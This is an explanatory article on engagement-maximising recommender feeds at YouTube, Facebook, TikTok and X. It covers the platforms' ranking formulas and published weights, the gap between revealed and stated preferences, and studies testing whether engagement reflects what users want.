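# Engagement-maximising recommender algorithms and the line between recommending and manipulating

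## What recommender systems do and why their influence is disputed

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from a set too large to look through. Such systems pick the next video on YouTube and TikTok, the posts at the top of Facebook and Instagram, the films on a Netflix home page and the profiles on Tinder. On social media, they mostly rank posts by predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded user actions such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing and returning. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted 3.60 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026.

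Critics argue that software built to raise engagement ends up manipulating its users. Defenders answer that it shows people more of what they already choose. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as whether a feed can change anyone's politics or desires, and partly about where recommending stops and manipulation starts. Manipulation here roughly means influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

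### Why platforms rank posts

The simplest feed is chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Facebook's feed once worked this way, as Gizmodo noted in a report on internal company documents, and Instagram's did until 2016. Chronological order needs no predictions and any user can check it, but it works poorly when there are many posts. Someone who follows 400 accounts and opens the app at 8 p.m. will see what people posted at 7:30, while a sister's news from that morning is far below.

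Facebook said it ranked posts because there was far more information than one person could consume. Mosseri (2016), who then ran the News Feed, wrote in *Building a Better News Feed for You* that the company could hardly imagine this problem when it launched the feed in 2006. He described the ideal as the ten stories a user would pick out after looking through thousands. Video platforms face a harder version of the problem, because most of their content comes from people the viewer has never heard of. By the 2010s the largest platforms' catalogues held hundreds of millions of items, according to *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), a comparative history of software that acts on users' behalf. Platforms need some way to select from catalogues that size, but what the selection should aim for is an open question.

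The answer depends heavily on advertising. Facebook and Instagram are free to use, and their owner, Meta, sells advertising space between posts. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion in 2025, about 98 percent of Meta's $201.0 billion revenue (Meta, 2026). Users who scroll for longer pass more advertisements, so Meta is in effect selling their attention. Mosseri wrote in 2016 that showing people what interests them was right and also good for business, because they would then spend more time on the feed.

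Ranking does increase the time people spend on a platform. Meta (2025) credited better recommendations with a 5 percent increase in time spent on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, and a 10 percent increase on Threads, its text-based app. According to Gizmodo, a Facebook employee's May 2018 presentation on whether ranking was good reported that it increased time on the site, but that employees had found it fostered worse friendships.

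Meta's commercial motive in ranking content is to keep people coming back over months and years, which sometimes means giving up money today. The best public account of its incentives comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, brought and lost. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta had pushed short videos into its apps, even though they carried fewer advertisements and cost it revenue in the short term, because it feared losing users to TikTok altogether. The court also described an experiment in which Facebook showed no advertisements to a small group of users, who then spent 7 percent more time on the platform. Meta therefore sets the number of advertisements each user sees partly by how much they put that user off.

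### How the target changed

Consumer recommender systems of the mid-2000s aimed mainly at relevance, returning items related to what a user had searched for, bought or rated. Amazon used collaborative filtering, which recommends products bought by customers with similar purchase histories. Gamba and colleagues point out that a shopper could more or less see how this worked. YouTube's early recommendations relied on click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it.

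Clicks turned out to be a poor target, because a misleading picture or title can attract clicks to a video that nobody wants to finish. In 2012 YouTube switched its target to watch time, first for suggested videos in March and then, as it later announced, for search results. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* told video makers that the site would now favour videos that lengthened a whole viewing session, counting all the videos a person watched afterwards. Viewing time across the site rose immediately.

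YouTube justified the change by saying that more watching was a sign of happier viewers, meant more engaged audiences for creators, and created more chances to earn revenue. Gamba and colleagues separate a quality explanation (watch time exposes clickbait) from a revenue explanation (longer sessions hold more advertisements). Both can be true, as they note, which makes the episode hard to interpret. The change probably did remove many bad videos from people's suggestions. It also made the measure of viewers' satisfaction nearly identical to the measure of YouTube's income, so the company could no longer easily tell from its figures when the two diverged.

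In January 2018, Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, and posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. The company called this aim "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted they would spend less time on the site.

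Facebook also had a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually leave. The company's measure of success gave a like one point and a substantial comment thirty. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

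However, quarrels often draw comments. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts now did best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. One Polish political party's social media team told Facebook researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative. That figure is the party's own estimate, and both the party and BuzzFeed had an interest in blaming the algorithm. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own work, and wrote that the approach had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. A Facebook spokesman replied to the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

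TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, dropped the convention of starting a feed with a user's friends. Its main feed, For You, shows videos from anyone. TikTok (2023) explains that new users either pick a few categories, such as pets or travel, or see popular videos, and that the system then adjusts to what they like, replay and finish. A creator's follower count is not a direct factor. This feed accounts for more than 70 percent of the time people spend on TikTok.

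The older platforms followed. Meta added Reels, a format for short videos from strangers, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added Shorts. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia attributed much of this to friends posting less in public and sending private messages instead. The shift gives the ranking system more influence over what users see, because a feed of friends' posts is limited by whom the user knows, while a feed of strangers' videos can draw on almost anything that anyone has uploaded.

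### What people want, and how anyone could tell

Arguments over feeds depend on a few terms that are easy to confuse. If a woman spends an hour watching house renovation clips on a video app and sends one to a friend, the hour of watching and the shared clip are her engagement.

Her revealed preference is what an observer would infer from her behaviour, in this case that she wanted renovation videos more than sleep. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. If surveyed the next morning, she may well say that she would rather have gone to bed. The same gap appears among Meta's users, who say in surveys that they want more posts from friends but spend most of their time on videos from strangers.

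A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The woman may wish she did not feel like watching anything at eleven at night. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) takes this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose standard case is the addict who wants the drug and wants not to want it. A second-order desire differs from a survey answer, because people can answer a survey without much thought and can hold considered wishes about themselves that no survey has asked about.

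A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the system showed them. It would be a preference shift if the woman had no interest in renovation in the spring, the app showed her a few renovation clips, and by autumn she was looking for them and pricing tiles. If she had always been keen on houses and the app had only detected that interest, there would have been no shift, but her viewing record might look much the same. Much of the research on feeds is aimed at distinguishing these two cases.

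### The dispute

Every way of ordering posts influences what people see. A chronological feed favours people who post often and when others are looking, and an alphabetical one would favour people whose names come early in the alphabet. People also influence each other through recommendations. Brown observes that they choose restaurants, careers and partners partly on the advice of others, and are usually glad of it. A charge of manipulation against a feed therefore has to rest on how the feed influences people or whose purposes that influence serves, since every newspaper editor and helpful friend influences people too.

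Defenders of these systems argue that a feed gives people what they choose. Nobody makes them watch, and a system based on what they do saves them from searching and may serve them better than one based on their survey answers. The District Court took this view when it described Meta's move to short videos as "a profit-maximizing corporation giving its customers what they want", although the case was about competition, not manipulation.

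Critics argue that feeds detect weaknesses in people's judgement and exploit them to steer behaviour. Brown reports a version of this argument from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities for the manipulator's ends and leaves them with decisions they cannot endorse as their own. On this view, platforms cannot defend a feed by pointing to what people clicked, because the exploitation produced those clicks.

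The two sides need some agreement on what a particular feed changed before either can be right about it. It could have changed at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The first is what a person sees, which ranking changes by definition. Researchers can measure it by recording the posts that appear on the screen.

The experiments described in the Meta case show that changing what people see does not always change what they do. When Instagram gave Reels to most users and withheld it from a comparison group, those with Reels spent almost 50 percent more time in the app. But when Facebook put 20 percent more friends' content in some users' feeds and 20 percent less in others', time spent hardly changed in either group.

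It is harder to measure people's beliefs about, for example, whether a rumour is true or how hostile the other party's voters are. Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts. This is good evidence that the ranking showed people false claims, but it does not establish how many of them believed the claims. Someone who comments on a false story may be objecting to it.

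Finally, recommender systems may change what people want or how they see themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a woman from a conservative Muslim family who regards herself as a progressive. Her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she must be behaving like one, and she starts seeing less of her relatives. The system may have picked those posts only because of the neighbourhood she lives in. In that case, the posts are not evidence of her religious views, and her idea of herself has changed because she guessed wrongly why she was shown them.

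## How a feed scores and orders posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its feed's code, so it offers the clearest view of how a feed ranks posts. It first released code in March 2023 and updated it in 2025. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that X published a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to do so within a week. Larger releases followed in May and August.

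X's system follows the same plan as most large feeds. Brown divides it into four stages, drawing on Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, who write about recommender design. The platform removes posts that break its rules, cuts the rest (potentially millions) to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each of those, and then adjusts the order so that, for instance, one author does not fill the screen.

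### One request, step by step

When a user opens X's For You feed, a program called Home Mixer assembles it, according to the notes to X's May release (X, 2026). The program first fetches the posts the user recently liked, replied to or shared, along with details such as the accounts and topics they follow.

Home Mixer then gathers candidates, the posts it might show her. Some come from Thunder, a store that keeps everyone's recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts she follows. Others come from Phoenix, X's machine-learning system, which searches the whole platform for posts from accounts she doesn't follow.

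That search has to be quick, because no system could analyse every post on X in detail each time someone opens the app. Phoenix therefore uses one neural network to turn the user and her history into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a second network to turn each post into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until users' vectors match those of the posts they engage with. Phoenix measures the match with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions in the two vectors and adds up the results.

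In a simplified example with three numbers per vector, a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1, −0.4) and that of a post about laying tiles is (0.8, 0.0, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.72 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.92. A post about football transfers with the vector (−0.2, 0.9, 0.3) gets −0.18 + 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.21. Phoenix would retrieve the first post and not the second. The small demonstration model that X published in May uses 256 numbers in each vector. Nobody assigns a meaning to each number, so an engineer can see that a user and a post match without knowing what they have in common.

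Filters then remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts that are too old. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that about 1,700 candidates entered the process in the 2025 version of the system and that the age limit was 48 hours.

The remaining posts go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a chatbot model made by its sister company xAI. A chatbot's transformer predicts the next word in a sequence by weighting the earlier words according to how much they matter for the prediction. Phoenix applies the same method to a user's past actions to predict what she will do with a given post. If the post is a video of someone restoring a staircase, the renovation posts she replied to last week should count for more than a joke she liked.

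The model makes its predictions for each candidate post using the user's history, but not the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same predictions whichever posts it is competing with, so X can store and reuse its score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the August code, X keeps scores for three minutes, so someone who refreshes the feed immediately may see much the same posts.

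For each candidate, the May version predicts fifteen actions. Eleven are signs of interest: liking the post, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on it, clicking on the author's profile, watching the video, enlarging the photo, sharing, lingering over the post (which engineers call dwelling) and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. X then combines the predictions into a ranking score, the number that decides a post's place in one user's feed:

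**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)**

The weights for the four hostile actions are negative, so a post that the user seems likely to report or mute moves down.

X then adjusts the totals before the final ranking. It scales down the second and later posts by the same author. In the August code, the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 percent and the fourth about 34 percent, with a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent of their score.

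Home Mixer then sorts the posts and takes the top 50. It checks these for spam, violence and deleted posts, and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares for any that fail the check. X may reorder the posts afterwards so that advertisements appear next to suitable material.

X wrote in May that it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system, meaning the measures of relevance that its engineers used to design. That is true of the predictions, which the transformer learns from users' behaviour, but people at X still chose the weights, the discount for strangers' posts and the limit on repeated authors.

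### How the weights change the order

A small example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Brown reproduces an illustrative formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that weights a like at 1, a comment at 3, a share at 10 and expected dwell time at 4. Suppose a feed ranks a friend's holiday photo and an angry post about politics using the invented predictions below. The predictions for likes, comments and shares are probabilities, and dwell time is in minutes.

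| Signal | Weight | Photo: prediction | Photo: points | Political post: prediction | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| **Score** | | | **1.56** | | **2.88** |

The political post scores much higher, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the company cuts the weight of a comment to 0.5 and of a share to 1, and stops counting dwell time, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.22 and the political post scores 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.18, so the photo comes first. If the company only stopped counting dwell time, the political post would still lead by 0.88 to 0.36.

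The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases, and only the company's choices have changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating how a user will react, which is a forecast that can turn out right or wrong, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is "a judgment made by the platform". Data cannot establish that a comment deserves three times the weight of a like. A company can choose its weights by experiment, keeping whichever set brings people back most often over several months, but it has then chosen return visits as its goal.

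Thorburn and colleagues' formula also subtracts 6 times the probability that a post comes from a fake account, 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. These probabilities are estimates of what kind of post it is, not of how this user will react. In the example, a 14 percent chance that the political post is clickbait would lower its score by 1.4, to 1.48, just below the photo's. Some platforms also add predictions of how users would answer a survey about the post.

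Thorburn and colleagues conclude that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". This accurately describes the formulas, but how far a given platform pursues engagement depends on the size of the penalties and the reason for them. A company may penalise clickbait because it thinks clickbait is bad for people, or because annoyed users eventually leave.

### The weights X published

X's January and May releases contained the formula without the numbers. The August release added them, along with ranking code that people outside the company can run, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today, a trade publication for marketers, listed the main weights in rounded form:

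| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking it "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that one particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Some users mistakenly divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes. If Phoenix predicts a 20 percent chance that a user will like a post and a one in 5,000 chance that she will report it, the like adds 0.1 to the score and the report subtracts only about 0.05.

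According to comments in X's code, the weights partly make up for how common each action is, since a rare action would otherwise hardly affect the score. This makes it harder to infer the company's priorities from the table. Social Media Today concluded from the weight of 20 for copying a link that the system is mainly designed to drive shares. That may be true, but we can't tell from the weight without also knowing the typical probability of copying a link. If users copied links a hundred times less often than they liked posts, copying links would contribute less to the average score than likes do.

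When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20, which favours conversations between people who know each other. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies to a post labelled as reply bait no longer count. In early December, the X user Mick noted in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the code, that the public version lacks the final switch for this rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is on.

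The weights also change often. The weight of a reply was 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in August 2026. According to Mick, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had risen in four steps since August, from 43.2 to 55.72. After the first code release in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that its table of weights would be useful only as long as the company kept the numbers up to date. Research on feeds also goes out of date. A study of X carried out in 2023, for example, measured the effects of a formula that X no longer uses.

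Li and Gao argue that adjusting the weights doesn't fix the deeper problem of adding the predictions together. In a sum, a high chance of a like can make up for a low chance of a reply, so a post can rank well even if it is expected to get hardly any replies. They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility websites and 46.4 percent on posts linking to credible ones.

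In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure that low-credibility posts received, and sometimes increased it. A threshold reduced this exposure more, without lowering total engagement, by scaling down the score of any post that was unlikely to draw enough replies and quotes, however many likes it was likely to get.

I would not put much weight on the exact results.

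The study is a simulation that treats replying as thoughtful and liking as a reflex, which fits badly with Facebook's discovery that quarrels draw comments. But the argument about adding signals together does not depend on that assumption. A platform that cared about a particular signal could require a minimum level of it, rather than letting a surplus of another signal make up for a shortfall.

### What outsiders still cannot check

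Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed in X's 2025 code and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They found 13 points where the running code depended on something X had not released. For instance, all 30 ranking weights were set to 0.0 in the public version, while X kept the real values elsewhere.

The August 2026 release filled that gap for the new system, but others remain. In May, X supplied only a miniature version of Phoenix. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, says that X published the design of the full model without its trained parameters, the numbers it has learned from users' behaviour. X also withheld the instructions for Grox, the component that classifies posts, and several of the cut-offs that determine when a rule applies. An outsider can therefore calculate a post's score for a user with an assumed 4 percent chance of replying,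 but cannot find out the chance that X's live model predicts for that user.

X's public 2023 code showed that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 when ranking them for the subscribers' followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 X no longer used those multipliers, but the author's subscription status was an input to its ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether this raised or lowered scores, or by how much. As companies replace written rules with trained models, publishing the code reveals less about whether people can buy reach.

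In X's 2025 system, the Grok language model could mark posts as spam or low quality, and filters could remove the spam, but the code did not define either term. Grok could also label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to X's code comments, that label is a statistic with no effect on recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this, but they could not trace what other X systems did with the logged counts.

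Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Researchers told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that the January release lacked the kind of openness they needed to understand the platform. Still, X has released more than any competitor, and the code makes the general method clear.

### What is known about Facebook and TikTok

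For Facebook and TikTok, the public record consists mostly of leaked documents, such as those describing Facebook's 2018 points system for likes and comments. *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation also using leaked documents, reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", five times the weight of a like. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

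That episode is a real-world version of the example with the photo and the political post. Facebook changed which posts rose to the top by changing the weight it gave an angry reaction, without needing to predict better who would react angrily. The episode also shows that a harmful weight does not always increase activity, since activity did not measurably fall when Facebook gave this one up.

Smith (2021) made TikTok's formula public by reporting on an internal document in the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*. In simplified form, TikTok added four products: the predicted chance of a like times the value of a like, the same for a comment, the same for playing the video at all, and the expected playing time times a value for playing time. X uses the same kind of sum. The article did not give the four values, so outsiders could not use the formula to work out which of two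 videos would rank higher.

### Why watch time tells a feed so much

Playing time stands out in TikTok's formula because it needs no deliberate act. A viewer has to tap a button to like a video, and most viewers of most videos do not. But everyone who sees a video watches it for some time, even if only a second before swiping away.

If someone spends twenty minutes watching clips of about twenty seconds each to the end, the app records about sixty viewing times. If she quickly skips half of the clips, it records more, because she gets through more of them. In the same twenty minutes, she might like two videos and comment on none. Her viewing times are also more detailed than her likes, since the app can distinguish a clip she left after two seconds from one she left after fifteen or watched three times.

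The layout of a short-video app also helps. One clip fills the screen and plays automatically, so it is clear what the viewer was watching and when she lost interest. A page of text posts may show several at once, and any of them could have caused a pause in scrolling.

A feed that scored videos by seconds watched would favour long ones, because a one-minute video can collect more viewing time than a ten-second one even if viewers liked it less. Platforms can correct for this by looking at whether people finish or replay a clip, and TikTok says it uses both signals. X has built a prediction of whether a user will finish a video longer than thirty seconds, but according to Mick, it had a weight of zero in December.

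Companies also differ in how heavily they weight the time a user is expected to spend on a post. In X's August formula, each expected second adds 0.004, so thirty seconds adds 0.12, as much as a 24 percent chance of a like. In the illustrative formula above, the same thirty seconds adds 2 points, twice as much as a like predicted with certainty.

Users have less control over watch time than over any other signal. They can keep the system from learning from their likes by not liking anything, and the feed will work much as before, but they cannot watch a video without the system recording how long they watched.

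## How far engagement measures what users want

One good reason for platforms to learn from what people do is the quantity of data it gives them. A short-video app records a viewing time for every clip, but it would soon lose its viewers if it asked a survey question after each one.

Behaviour is also harder to fake than survey answers. It is easy to tell a survey that you want more foreign news, but watching a report on a foreign election takes several minutes. People often give survey answers that make them look good, if only to themselves, and they have less reason to pretend when scrolling alone.

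People often cannot explain their tastes. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) gives the example of choosing between plates of nachos, where we know which we prefer but not how we decided. A system that relied on users' descriptions of what they like would miss a lot of it. The paper concludes that replacing behaviour with stated preferences would not fix recommender systems.

### What a twelve-second view can mean

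Brown objects that the same behaviour can have different causes. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping on the next for twelve seconds. The system will probably then recommend more videos like the second. He may have enjoyed it and want more. It may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two kinds. He may think such videos are a waste of time and prefer the kind he skipped, or a third kind the feed did not offer. He may have hated it and watched anyway. Or he may not have watched it at all, because his spouse had started talking to him.

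The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown doubts that stopping for a flashy video even counts as a decision. He compares the problem to one raised by the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we cannot infer people's preferences from their choices alone. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack.

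More data would solve part of this problem. Spouses, for example, interrupt good and bad videos alike, so the interruptions should largely cancel out over thousands of views. Replays and taps on "not interested" help too. But suppose a man stops to watch every video of a street fight and regrets it every time. His viewing record is consistent, and more of it will make the system better at predicting that he will watch the next fight without showing whether he wants it in his feed.

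### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

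In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it isn't interested, the reflective self decides whether to continue by weighing the app against other uses of the time. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

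A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gets something out of each item, and after each one there is a probability *q* that it wants to continue. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps liking what it sees, which happens with probability *p* each time. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The paper calls *p* "moreishness". If an item in the first phase is worth *v*, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere, then:

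**expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1. Here are four feeds that a platform might offer the same user:

| Feed | q | p | Items she wants | Items after she has had enough | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
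| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Most moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The platform can see only the session length. If it tests the second and third feeds against the original, both lengthen the session from 5 items to 8, so they look like equal improvements. But the second feed makes the user better off and the third makes her worse off.

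A platform that keeps raising *p* to lengthen sessions ends up with the fourth feed, where sessions are as long as they can get and the user gains nothing from them. If it raises *p* any further, the user's reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app, so her time on the platform drops from its maximum to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts. The model also suggests that return visits, which platforms often use to check their ranking, are a weak test of how much users benefit. A user who keeps coming back expects some benefit, but that benefit could be 8 or 0.5.

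Moreishness, the quality that keeps people watching, is not always bad. If the most gripping videos are also better, time spent and benefit rise together at first and diverge only later. The problem can also arise without greed, because the platform in the model is trying to make its users happy but misjudges what they want.

In the model, a worse feed can produce longer sessions, but whether this happens on a given platform has to be tested with data. The model also assumes that what users want on reflection is what counts, but someone who meant to spend the evening on a tax return and watched comedians instead may not have made a mistake.

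### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested a real feed by asking people about the posts in it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding the page so they could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

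Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet they reported what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also answered questions about its slant and its hostility to political opponents. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any feed, so the researchers compared the ranked set with the chronological one to estimate what the ranking added.

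The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | – | +0.24 |
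| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets the ranking selected, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility to opponents, compared with 52 and 38 percent of the chronological ones.

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, which also made them a little happier, so the audit does not support a general claim that Twitter showed people things they did not want. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased time on the site, but the company could not have learned of this political preference from that figure alone.

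Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's.

But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who say they want less hostility may mostly want less of it aimed at them, so a feed based on what they say they want could become more one-sided.

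In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side, so the one-sidedness may be avoidable. The simulated timeline also drew on only twenty tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, and these may have included few civil tweets from opponents.

The audit is good evidence about what Twitter's ranking selected in early 2023, but weaker evidence about the effects of reading such a feed for months. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered a questionnaire about every tweet, which is a much more deliberate way of reading than scrolling. To check whether participants' own biases had distorted their descriptions of the tweets, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and got similar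 results.

### Limits people set for themselves

People who complain about their feeds keep using them, so a defender of engagement could argue that their complaints are weak evidence of what they want. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) responded to this argument by giving people a way to act on their complaints. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

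A randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily time limits. Changes took effect the next day, and most participants could not override a limit immediately, so they had to decide a day ahead how long they could scroll. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Participants valued three weeks of access to the limits at $4.20 on average.

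Setting a time limit is behaviour too, so it reveals a preference as much as scrolling does. If a woman limits herself to thirty minutes of Instagram on Monday and would happily scroll for ninety on Tuesday, both facts are evidence of what she wants, but a feed trained on her scrolling uses only the second.

The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than the comparison group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Some of the original use was therefore habit, which faded when people had a reason to break it.

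Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. This estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes they measured directly, because it depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), put the figure below 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones.

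The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their ideal use, so simply offering the limits would probably have had a smaller effect. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short-video feeds, which could have made the problem worse. Most importantly for recommender systems, it did not vary how the apps ranked posts. People might have overused the apps because of notifications, messages from friends or boredom, so we can't tell how many of the 22 minutes were due to ranking.

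### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension that could change what they saw without the platforms' help. After recording for two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a random group, without telling them. Content counted as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough that a reader might leave the discussion. Over six weeks, the extension hid 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies that this group would have seen on the three sites.

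The group's engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations on a combined index, and its time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Their own posts and comments were also less toxic.

If these figures measured what people want, they would mean that toxic posts improve a feed. The researchers tested this interpretation in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers then asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts in a future task. There was some evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount, and participants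 found the post with swearing more entertaining than a cleaner version.

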